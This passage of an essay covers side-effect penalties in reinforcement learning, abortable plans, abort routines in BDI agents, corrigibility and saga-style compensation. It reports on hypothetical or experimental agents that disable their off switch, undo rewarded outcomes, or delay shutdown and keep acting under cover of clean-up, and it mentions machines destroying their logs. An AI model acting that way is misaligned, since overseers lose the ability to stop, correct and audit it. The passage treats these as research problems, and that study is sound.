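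Compensation then covers what restoration leaves out, such as the fees the dock's owners lost while nobody could use it. Courts often order compensation without first ordering repair, and Gardner thinks they have practical reasons for this. A court can supervise and enforce a payment more easily than a repair, and a payment doesn't require people who have fallen out to work together. An agent who can repair the dock without a court's involvement has less reason to skip the repair.

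Between private people, acknowledgement should usually come first, although the international rules put it last, as a remedy for whatever restitution and compensation cannot make good. The cabin's owner can't choose between money and a new window until he knows who broke the old one, and he may not visit until spring. Before the hiker leaves, he should leave a note with his name, his address and what he took, and board up the window to keep the snow out.

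## Impact penalties and the agent that undoes too much or too little

The hiker boards up the cabin window because he knows, without being told, that the owner won't want snow on the floor. Engineers can't count on the software agents they train to know such things. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a higher score, called a reward. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room but forgets about the vase in its path, the robot will learn to knock over the vase whenever that is quicker. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. AI researchers call this the side effects problem.

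In the late 2010s, several groups tried a general remedy: subtracting a penalty for changing the world from the agent's reward. The agent was supposed to do its job and otherwise leave things as they were. But the early designs failed in opposite ways when the agent had already changed something. Some agents undid what they had been rewarded for, while others had no reason to repair a harm, even one they could have fixed quickly.

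### A price on changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*, *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, and *s′* is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s′*, and the weight *β* sets how large the penalty is for a given deviation. With a suitable *β*, the penalty for breaking a vase is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the reward for making an omelette. The robot then goes round the vase but still breaks the eggs, which a ban on all irreversible actions would have prevented.

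Designers have mostly chosen between three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction from the start* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- *Stepwise inaction* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did up to the previous step, and then nothing.

Penalizing an agent for departing from the starting state causes trouble when anything besides the agent can change the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a test set in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can never return, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches him. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found similar behaviour in more complex test worlds where some patterns appear at random. Agents penalized for departing from the initial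 layout had an incentive to destroy the new patterns, and the penalty made them less safe in this respect than agents without one.

A baseline of inaction from the start avoids this, because the customer would have eaten his sushi anyway. It separates the agent's effects from everyone else's, just as we would want to separate Bob's pull on the trolley switch from the gust of wind. But the designer has to define "doing nothing". For a cleaning robot, it can mean standing still. For a program driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash. With a stepwise baseline, such a program could spill coffee over the passengers without being penalized, since the crash would have spilled it too.

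Chance also makes the comparison harder. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. So it needs to know what would have happened on this visit, not the average over all ten. A simulator can replay the visit with the same random numbers, but it is unclear how anyone could do that outside a simulator. Waldron had the same doubt about knowing what would have happened to stolen land.

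### Measuring how far the world has moved

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Its drawback is that it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in its place:

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = (1/*N*) · Σ max(*R*(*s′*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

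The sum runs over every possible state *x* of the world, and *N* is the number of those states. *R*(*s*, *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. If chance plays no part, it equals *γⁿ*, where *n* is the number of steps on the shortest route from *s* to *x* and *γ* is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Distant states then have lower reachability than near ones, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If *γ* is exactly 1, every state the agent can reach has a reachability of 1, however distant it is. Because of the "max", the sum includes losses of reachability but not gains.

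Suppose a kitchen has ten states, *γ* is 1, and all ten are reachable from the baseline. The deviation is 0.2 if breaking a vase makes two of them unreachable, and 0.8 if setting fire to the kitchen makes eight unreachable. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. They assume that the designer may have specified the wrong reward and will want to correct it later. The correction is futile if the agent has already smashed the equipment that the right goal requires. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, so their method, *attainable utility preservation*, tries to leave the agent about as able as before to pursue a collection of other goals. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

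penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent's total reward is

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The sum runs over the other goals, each with its own auxiliary reward function. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect under goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), and dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight *λ* roughly reflects how strongly the designer suspects that *r* is wrong.

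This formula already includes the stepwise baseline, because it compares acting with doing nothing in the current state. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Gains count because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

### The vase on the belt

Both groups studied an agent that must rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. If nobody touches the vase, it reaches the end and breaks. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would break at step 4, the agent lifts it off at step 2, and the agent loses 1 point for every step in which the vase differs from the baseline.

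Suppose the baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing from the start, so that the vase is broken from step 4 onwards. An agent that lifts the vase off and then stands still differs from this baseline from step 2 to step 20, which is 19 steps, and ends with 50 − 19 = 31 points. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt at step 3 and the vase breaks at step 6, it differs for only four steps and ends with 46. It keeps the reward for the rescue, and the penalty stops once the vase breaks. Researchers use the term *offsetting* for any case in which an agent cancels the effects of its own earlier actions.

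Adjusting the weight does not help. If the penalty is *w* points for each step of difference, the agent scores 50 − 19*w* for keeping the vase safe and 50 − 4*w* for putting it back, so putting it back scores higher for any *w* above zero. Once *w* exceeds 12.5, the agent does best by never touching the vase.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. The comparison has to look ahead because harm is often delayed. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, hardly anything has changed a moment later, and by the time the vase hits the pavement, doing nothing would not have saved it. The designer therefore simulates the future twice, once after the agent's action and once after doing nothing, with the agent doing nothing further in either case. These simulations are called *inaction rollouts*.

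Suppose that a difference between a whole vase and a broken one in the rollouts now carries a single penalty of 10 points. At step 2, lifting the vase keeps it whole and doing nothing lets it break, so the agent loses 10 points by lifting it and has 40 left. At step 3 the baseline has changed, because the vase is off the belt and would stay there if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing therefore carries no penalty. Putting the vase back would break it when it would otherwise have survived, which would add another 10-point penalty, so the agent leaves it where it is.

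### The door left open

Krakovna and colleagues recommended a version of the stepwise baseline but changed their minds in their 2020 paper. They describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house, so the agent should close the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline and the same penalties as before, the agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, because in the rollout it then does nothing and the vase breaks. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break whether it does nothing or walks to the shop, so walking to the shop adds no penalty. Closing the door would take an extra step, which loses the agent, say, 1 point. It wouldn't recover the 10 points already lost, so the agent scores higher by letting the vase break.

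Attainable utility preservation seems to make this worse. Closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, and a measure that counts changes in both directions adds another 10 points to the penalty for saving it. The table compares the two examples using that kind of measure. The door rows leave out the reward for reaching the shop, and assume that under inaction from the start, a broken vase incurs a penalty of 1 point a step for ten steps.

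| What the agent does | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the rescued vase safe | 31 | 40 |
| Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | 46 | 30 |
| Leaves the door open | −10 | −10 |
| Closes the door | −1 | −21 |

The baseline of inaction from the start gives the right result for the door but the wrong one for the vase, while the stepwise baseline does the opposite. If the measure counts only losses, closing the door comes to −11 under the stepwise baseline, which is still worse than leaving it open.

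Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) generalise from the two cases in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so undoing it is desirable. Keeping the vase on the belt unbroken is a consequence of completing the task, and often the reason for setting it, so undoing it is undesirable. The available baselines either permit both kinds of offsetting or prevent both, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that the problem was unsolved.

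The stepwise agent at the door resembles the poisoner from the discussion of the trolley switch, who still has time to warn her victim. If the baseline is reset at every moment, her silence counts as no harm, because once she has given the poison, the victim will die if she does nothing. Resetting the baseline this way therefore can't be the right account of letting oneself do harm.

### The falling weight

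Isaac Asimov described a similar gap in his 1947 short story "Little Lost Robot". His robots normally obey a law that forbids them to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. At a research station on an asteroid, people work near radiation that they can tolerate for a while but that destroys robots almost at once. The robots keep trying to rescue them, so the manufacturer supplies the station with robots that have only the first half of the law.

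Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, sees how such a robot could kill. It could let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight before it hit him, so letting go would not injure anyone. But according to LitCharts' study guide *Little Lost Robot*, the robot is no longer the active agent once it has let go, and it may stand by while the weight falls.

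The robot may drop the weight only because it could catch it, but once it has dropped the weight, no rule requires it to catch it. The open door example has a similar problem. A sensible designer lets the agent open the door because it can close it again, but the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

Inaction rollouts would stop the robot from letting go of the weight, at least if the penalty were large enough. They simulate the robot doing nothing after the release, so the simulated weight hits the man and the robot is penalised as soon as it lets go. Lindner and colleagues point out that under such rollouts an agent could plan a jump but not its landing, since the simulated agent does nothing once it is in mid-air. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next. That would let the agent jump, but it would also let the robot avoid the penalty for dropping the weight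 by predicting that it will catch it. If the robot predicts its own behaviour wrongly, or changes its mind while the weight is falling, it has repeated the householder's mistake of valuing a trench on the assumption that someone will fill it in.

### The gridworld tests

The experiments on these designs used *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning program for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, chose the best weight for each, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

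In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the customer's dish when the baseline was the starting state, and to leave it alone with either of the other baselines. On another board, a box blocked the agent's way. The short route pushed the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushed it aside. The simple measure of how hard it is to get back failed with every baseline, because any push made the starting position unreachable and so earned the maximum penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the longer route every time. On the vase board, every measure passed with the stepwise baseline. When the baseline was inaction from the start, most of the measures led the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

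Turner and colleagues ran five tests. In Options, the agent must not push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it must not bump into a person who is pacing, and in Correction, it must not disable its off switch. Offset uses the vase on the belt. In Interference, the agent must not stop a pallet on its way to someone. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though five were enough on the Options board.

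| Design | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without simulating the future | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
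| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only the full method passed all five tests. It had an advantage over relative reachability, which was tested with inaction from the start as its baseline and a measure that counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their choices on those two points, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which measure is superior.

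Turner and colleagues report that relative reachability fails Offset, and note that Krakovna and colleagues had reported a pass. The results differ because of the discount factor, *γ*. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so if *γ* is 1 it has lost no options, the penalty is zero, and there is nothing to offset. Turner and colleagues used a *γ* of 0.996. At that value, saving the vase counts as a small loss at every step, because the states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away. The agent gets rid of the loss by breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues found both results when they varied the discount in a later version of their paper.

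The pass is less reassuring than it looks, because a measure with *γ* set to 1 ignores every change the agent could reverse, whether or not it ever does. This is the same problem as Asimov's gap. An agent under this measure could empty all the cupboards onto the floor without penalty, since it could still put everything back.

Another, smaller disagreement concerns off switches. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless *λ* was above 1. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each test.

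None of these boards included a door. In every test that involved offsetting, the right behavior was to undo nothing, and the agent with no penalty passed Offset because it never undoes what it has earned a reward for. The tests therefore could not reveal a design that undoes too little. Krakovna and colleagues analyzed the door example in theory in 2020, but their experiments that year again used sushi, vases and boxes.

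### What later work has kept

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of possible states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld. Some recent work has kept the form of the penalty and changed its inputs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes agents that imagine the results of an action before taking it. It adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave: the agent is penalized only once for each action and is not penalized for doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, comparing each proposed action with a default action in the current state.

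Both penalties take the present state as given, so neither would by itself give an agent a reason to go back and close a door. A designer who wants the agent to make such repairs would need something else in the system to supply that reason, such as a direct instruction to tidy up.

Another approach drops the baseline and penalises particular acts. *RLVP* (2026) trains a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracts points whenever the model issues a command that the environment flags as destructive, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell roughly sixfold compared with training on the outcome alone. The model rarely completed the tasks under either method, so we don't yet know how a more capable one would behave. The penalty presumably stays the same if the model restores the database afterwards. This suits harms that an agent should never cause, but it helps less with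 actions that the agent has to take, such as opening a door.

### One vase, two jobs

A better baseline could not solve the problem alone. Suppose a factory's belt carries vases to a crusher, and an agent moves one from the belt to a shelf. On Monday, the agent's job is to save vases that a worker put on the belt by mistake, so it should leave the vase on the shelf. On Tuesday, its job is to clean the belt, and the factory wants the vases crushed, so the agent moved the vase only to get it out of the way and should put it back. The physical situation is the same on both days, and so are the baseline, whichever one the designer picks, and the deviation from it. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world and the baseline must therefore be the same on both days, which leads to the wrong action on one of them unless something else corrects for it.

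*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent has done. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

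In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed getting the missing information from the task reward. They would return to the baseline of inaction from the start, which makes the agent close the door. They would also reward the agent for every step in which the rescued vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. If a whole vase earns 3 points a step and the penalty for the deviation is 1, the agent keeps the vase. On Tuesday nobody would offer those 3 points, so the agent would put the vase back. This division of labour is reasonable because designers find it easier to describe what they want done than everything they want left alone.

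Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding the agent for finishing the task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent disregard other harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, since the agent earns points bit by bit. And an agent that goes on earning after it has done its job has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the completed task causes, and could undo the rest. This handles the vase and the door, if somebody can supply the graph and the task has a definite goal. But it protects all the consequences of the task, and some of them may be harmful. If the agent puts the rescued vase on a shelf that then starts to give way over a walkway, the agent would have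 to leave the shelf as it is, because the rescue caused it to sag.

The designer could also return the stepwise penalty when the agent undoes a change. The agent would be penalized 10 points for opening the door and get them back for closing it, so closing the door would leave it 9 points better off. But if the measure counts changes in both directions, the agent could also be penalized 10 points for rescuing the vase and get them back by breaking it, which brings back the original fault. Counting only losses would prevent that, since the rescue would then carry no penalty to return. This works only because the designer has assumed that whole vases are better than broken ones. On Tuesday that assumption is false, and the agent would leave a cracked vase on the shelf.

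None of these schemes deals with a reason that changes partway through. Suppose the agent rescues a vase and the worker then tells it that the vase was cracked. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. Under the baseline of inaction from the start, it would already have put the vase back before hearing from the worker, and would have done so even if the vase had been sound.

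## Plans built to be called off midway

An agent that learns partway through a job that the reason for it has gone needs a way to stop without leaving a mess, which designers can try to build into the plan. In *Abortable plans*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes an AI told to paint a car pink. It starts by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and will do the painting. If the owner changes his mind and switches the AI off, the machines it has already made may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that, on one instruction, all of them quietly destroy themselves, including the copies.

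Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if the agent can readily change it to have very low net impact on the world. He means the combined effect of the part already carried out and the abort that follows. Scraping the car down to bare metal to remove one pink stripe would do badly by this standard.

### Pausing, shutting down, aborting and undoing

The owner could give the AI four different instructions, and each would leave something different in his garage.

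| Instruction | What the AI does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops work but keeps the goal and its notes | A half-pink car, and machines that go on copying unless the pause covers them too |
| Shut down | Takes no further action | The same, with nothing in charge of the machines |
| Abort | Drops the goal and runs a clean-up it prepared earlier | No machines, and perhaps some paint |
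| Undo | Works back towards the earlier state, even after finishing the job | The old colour, if the paint comes off |

Pausing is better than aborting when the owner is still deciding, because aborting discards the progress so far. Shutting down is better when the AI itself has gone wrong, because the AI would have to carry out the abort. An agent can start undoing a job after finishing it, but if it hasn't considered undoing until then, it may have already discarded what it needs.

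### Preparing the way out

The AI cannot easily add the self-destruct instruction later, because it would have to find every machine that lacks it. If it starts with one machine and the number doubles every ten minutes, there are 4,096 after two hours. An abort signal that then reaches 99.9 per cent of them leaves about four, which become 4,096 again in another hour and forty minutes. It would be safer to have each machine stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. A machine that drifts out of range then stops without anyone having to find it. Similarly, a drug approval can be set to expire unless the maker renews it.

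Most plans involve nothing so exotic, but they need similar preparation:

- The agent should record what was there before, what it has made or changed, and who is relying on it to finish.
- It should reserve enough money, time and materials for the clean-up, since people often call off a plan because these have run out.
- It should keep within reach whatever the clean-up will need, such as keys, passwords, permissions and a way to contact anyone it has hired.

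These preparations matter most when a half-finished job is worse than both a finished one and one that nobody started. Imagine a town that wants to replace the worn deck of its only footbridge. After costs, the new deck would leave the town 20 units better off. But halfway through, workers have taken up the old planks without laying new ones, and if the money runs out then, the town has no crossing and is 60 units worse off than before. For 5 units, the council could store the old planks and set aside the wages for putting them back. Calling off the work midway would then lose another 10 units instead of 60. If *p* is the chance of having to call it off midway, the expected values are

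without preparation: 20(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 20 − 80*p*

with preparation: 15(1 − *p*) − 15*p* = 15 − 30*p*

The preparation is worth making if *p* is above 10 per cent. If *p* is 30 per cent, the work has an expected value of −4 without the preparation and +6 with it, so the council should start the work only if it has made the preparation.

Finishing is sometimes better than turning back. If the council loses interest when the workers have laid nine tenths of the new deck, the cheapest way to get a usable bridge is to lay the rest. If it can afford to, the council could also avoid most of the problem by building the new bridge beside the old one and demolishing the old one last.

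### Agents with clean-up routines

Programmers have worked on a modest version of this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that keep separate track of their beliefs, goals and intended actions. A BDI agent picks from a library of ready-made plans, and a plan can contain sub-tasks that have plans of their own. Most of these systems had some way of handling a failed plan, but an agent usually just dropped a task it no longer needed.

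*Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) proposes a design in which the programmer can give each plan an *abort-method*, a routine that runs if the agent abandons the plan. This routine is separate from the one for failure. After a failure the task is still needed, so the agent may try another plan, whereas after an abort the task is no longer needed. Failure also spreads upwards from a sub-task to the task it belongs to, while an abort spreads downwards from a task to its sub-tasks.

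Their example is Alice, who has a software assistant that helps her submit papers to conferences. The assistant gets a number for the paper from a company registry and keeps track of her progress on the abstract. It then asks her manager for clearance to publish while it follows her progress on the paper itself, and finally it handles the submission. Clearance has a plan of its own: send the request, wait for a reply, and check that the reply is yes. Alice is still writing, and the manager has not yet replied, when she learns that she can't attend the conference. She tells the assistant to abort, and it works through the following steps:

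1. It identifies the sub-tasks that are still running, which are getting clearance and tracking the paper.
2. It stops waiting for the manager's reply and runs the abort-method of the clearance plan, which tells the manager that Alice no longer needs clearance.
3. It stops tracking the paper, which needs no clean-up.
4. When no sub-task is still running, it runs the abort-method of the main plan, which tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.
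5. It drops the task and does not look for another plan to achieve it.

The main plan has to stay in place until its sub-tasks are cleaned up, because dropping it earlier would also drop the clean-up. The clean-up does not strictly undo anything, since the manager still received a request and the registry still issued a number. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo what it did, and that trying to may do harm. Their abort-methods are meant to reach a stable state and recover resources where possible.

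The design can fail to clean up after sub-tasks that have already finished. If the manager approves the paper the day before Alice cancels, the clearance sub-task is complete, so its abort-method is never called. The main plan's abort-method cancels only the paper number. Unless the programmer has covered this case there, nobody tells the manager, who goes on expecting a paper. Finished steps can need cleaning up more than unfinished ones, as with machines that the painting AI has already built. One remedy, described in the next section, is to log each completed action with a way to compensate for it.

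Thangarajah and colleagues also assume that abort-methods never fail and are never aborted, because otherwise each clean-up might need its own clean-up, without end. They admit that this is a simplification. If an abort-method does fail, the agent drops it by default, so the registry might never be notified that the number is obsolete.

If Alice had only been unsure about the trip, a pause would have been better, since the manager could have kept considering the request. In *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (2008), Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues added a way to set tasks aside and reconsider them. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues later combined suspending, resuming and aborting in one formal account.

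### When to reopen a decision

An agent can use an abort-method only if it notices that the reason for its action has lapsed. Thangarajah and colleagues describe three occasions for considering an abort. An outside event may decide the outcome, as when the company starts giving people of Alice's rank automatic clearance. One of two parallel sub-tasks may fail, as when Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results, which makes her request for clearance pointless. Or priorities may change, as when Alice needs a new laptop and can't afford both that and the conference. Their 2007 design handles the first two but leaves out the third, which requires the agent to weigh one goal against another.

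An agent can't do that weighing all the time. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people form intentions partly so they can stop deliberating. Someone who has decided to spend the weekend in New York ignores invitations elsewhere unless one is exceptional. Bratman and two colleagues turned this into a design for artificial agents, in which a filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's plans and an override lets a few back in. Fabrizio Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. The override will therefore make mistakes, because a quicker test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

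Researchers tested several overrides in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear at random. Pollack and Ringuette had the agent reconsider its target whenever another hole was worth enough extra points. Kinny and Georgeff had it reconsider on a fixed schedule. In their simulations, never reconsidering before reaching the target worked better when the grid changed slowly, and reconsidering at every step worked best when it changed very fast.

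Counting points works only in a game with points. An agent could compare the overall desirability of its options instead, but working that out is most of what deliberation consists of. Cariani proposes a middle course. The agent should reopen a decision if some option that conflicts with its current intention is better by more than a set threshold on at least one factor that it can assess at little or no cost:

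*dᵢ*(alternative) − *dᵢ*(current) > *τᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is an option's score on factor *i*, such as points or closeness, and *τᵢ* is the threshold for that factor. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points and the threshold for points is 4. If a hole worth 8 appears, the agent reconsiders, but it may still keep its original target, for instance because the new hole is too far away. Cariani treats when to reconsider separately from how to revise a plan afterwards.

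Factors that take a lot of effort to assess never trigger this rule. Cariani endorses this, because an agent should not get bogged down in complex matters just to decide whether to think again. This is reasonable for holes in a grid but works less well for harmful means, because the harm is often hard to discover. Suppose the painting AI tracks its speed and paint use while solvent from its machines seeps into a neighbour's well. Nothing it can easily check has changed, so it goes on painting. Similarly, a doctor could not have learned from any easy observation that Makena did not work.

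The rule can also miss an advantage made up of small gains on several factors. If five factors each have a threshold of 4, an alternative that is better by 3 on each passes none of the thresholds, even if the factors simply add up and it is better by 15 overall. And the rule compares only options that answer the same question as the current intention. In Cariani's Tileworld example, the question is which hole to fill, and filling none is not among the answers. A designer who wants an agent to notice that it should give up has to list giving up as an option.

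An agent could combine the rule that takes little effort to apply with a few checks that take more, made at fixed points and especially before any step it can't undo. The painting AI would use Cariani's test from minute to minute, but would look at the well before releasing the machines and again before letting them multiply.

### Letting someone else correct the agent

Often another person will notice the lapse first. AI researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it is ready to let people correct it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose giving advanced AI models the overriding goal of keeping their principal, the person they answer to, able to guide, change and stop them. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, but its appendix illustrates the idea with dozens of short stories, each marked as an example or a counterexample.

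Potham and Harms want the agent's actions to be "easy to reverse and abort". In one story, the agent is painting the principal's car when he tells it to shut down. It begins to put the brushes away while asking whether to stop immediately or stow the paint first. In another, it is tidying a house and starts with changes that it can reverse, so it puts rubbish in a bin instead of burning it. The rubbish includes the principal's notes. An hour later he comes back angry, holding the paper, and the agent admits that it threw the notes away and offers its reasons. The mistake did him little harm because the agent had put the notes in the bin instead of burning them.

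The agent also makes small repairs without being asked. When it finds the refrigerator open, it closes the door, reasoning that the principal can warm the food up later but nobody can restore spoiled food. It then tells him, in case he left the door open for a reason. The agents in the previous section that let the wind break a vase had no motive to intervene.

For larger harms, the agent reports the problem and waits. When it realises that a factory it has built is accumulating toxic waste, it only describes the waste and the options to the principal and leaves the decision to him, even though it suspects he will tell it to ignore the problem. By contrast, an agent that is told to throw away a pantry of food but gives the unexpired tins to a food bank counts as a failure of corrigibility, because it is pursuing some aim other than the principal's control.

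The people living near the factory therefore have no claim on the agent. Gardner argued that the reasons behind an obligation persist after it is broken. If the reasons against harming the neighbours persist in the same way, a corrigible agent will act on them only when its principal does. Potham and Harms want the law to hold principals accountable for what their agents do, which would give the neighbours someone to sue. That may be the best arrangement while nobody can be sure that an agent's moral judgement is sound, but it means the harm will be repaired only if the principal chooses to repair it or a court orders it.

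### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority when they act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and people need to be able to correct these before they do damage. The company adds that it is not asking for blind obedience.

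Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement in its models to giving them strict rules, but it accepts that clear rules make more sense when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict what a model will do. Irreversible steps are an obvious place for such rules, because a model that misjudges one can't correct the mistake.

OpenAI (2025) separates two kinds of mistake in its Model Spec, its published rules for its models. A model may misunderstand what the user wants, so it should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's wishes, and ask where appropriate. It may also understand the task but carry it out badly. OpenAI's advice for limiting the damage from this second kind of mistake includes controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. In its later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI expects agents to fill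 in details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

Advice like this is mostly useful before anyone knows there is a mistake, but it also has implications for a model that discovers halfway through a task that it has deleted the wrong folder. Restoring the folder also requires assumptions about what the user wants, and the user may have saved new files under the old names since then. The model should therefore normally stop, report the deletion and ask before trying to repair it. It has a reason to act first only if waiting would make the loss permanent, as when a system is about to empty its recycle bin.

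Anthropic also places duties on businesses that connect Claude to machinery. New requirements apply from 12 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a French news report on the company's usage policy. If the equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment must be put into a safe state if the AI is disconnected. The second requirement deals with the problem of the pink car, because it covers the condition of the equipment after a shutdown. Cutting the power may not be enough to make a crane safe if it is holding a load in the air.

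### Clean-up as an excuse to continue

Any agent that cleans up after itself has a reason to keep acting after someone has told it to stop. This is harmless when the agent is putting away paintbrushes, but a more capable agent could use the same reason to justify almost anything. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, so that if it ever became dangerously capable, it would use its abilities to switch itself off. Conitzer sees several ways this could go wrong. The AI might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it really had been shut down. It might delay while it made major changes in the world to make its shutdown plan more likely to succeed. Or, if its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might put off shutting down until it had finished its other work.

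Conitzer therefore wants the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, and to influence the world little as it does so. He expects these aims to be hard to specify precisely. They can also conflict, since the agent painting the car needs a few more minutes to stop gracefully. When that agent asks for more time, the principal can see the brushes and judge whether the request is reasonable. If an AI working on a large computer network asks for another hour, its overseer may have no idea whether the hour is necessary.

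It helps to decide how the agent will clean up after an abort when the plan is approved. The approver can list what the agent may do, limit how long it may take, and forbid it to acquire new permissions or start other agents. Thangarajah and colleagues allow an abort-method to be any program, including one that starts new tasks as it runs. This lets the agent adapt, but whoever approves such a method can't know what they are agreeing to. A fixed list will sometimes leave more residue, which seems acceptable when people have reason to doubt the agent.

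Their assumption that nobody aborts an abort-method is also too generous for an agent that people don't fully trust. A person should be able to cut the clean-up short with an ordinary off switch and accept whatever mess remains. That person can then send someone else to clean it up, or rely on parts that stop by themselves, such as machines that need a signal to keep running.

The clean-up should also leave the agent's records intact. If the painting AI's machines destroy their logs along with themselves, the owner gets his garage back but cannot find out whether any of the machines reached the neighbour's well.

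## Recovery logs and declared reversals for agents that use tools

Alice's assistant could withdraw a request her manager was still considering, but it had no reliable way to withdraw one he had already granted. Twenty years earlier, the database paper *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) had proposed pairing each step of a long job with a second step that compensates for it. Engineers are now adapting the idea to agents built on language models, which book, pay, edit and delete by calling outside programs known as tools.

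### Sagas

A database usually handles a job as a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. The transaction holds the records it needs while it runs, and other users wait. This is fine for a job that lasts milliseconds, but a job that lasts hours can hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each transaction takes effect at once, and other users can work in between. The programmer has to supply a compensating transaction for each step. If steps 1 and 2 succeed and step 3 fails, the database runs the compensation for step 2 and then the one for step 1.

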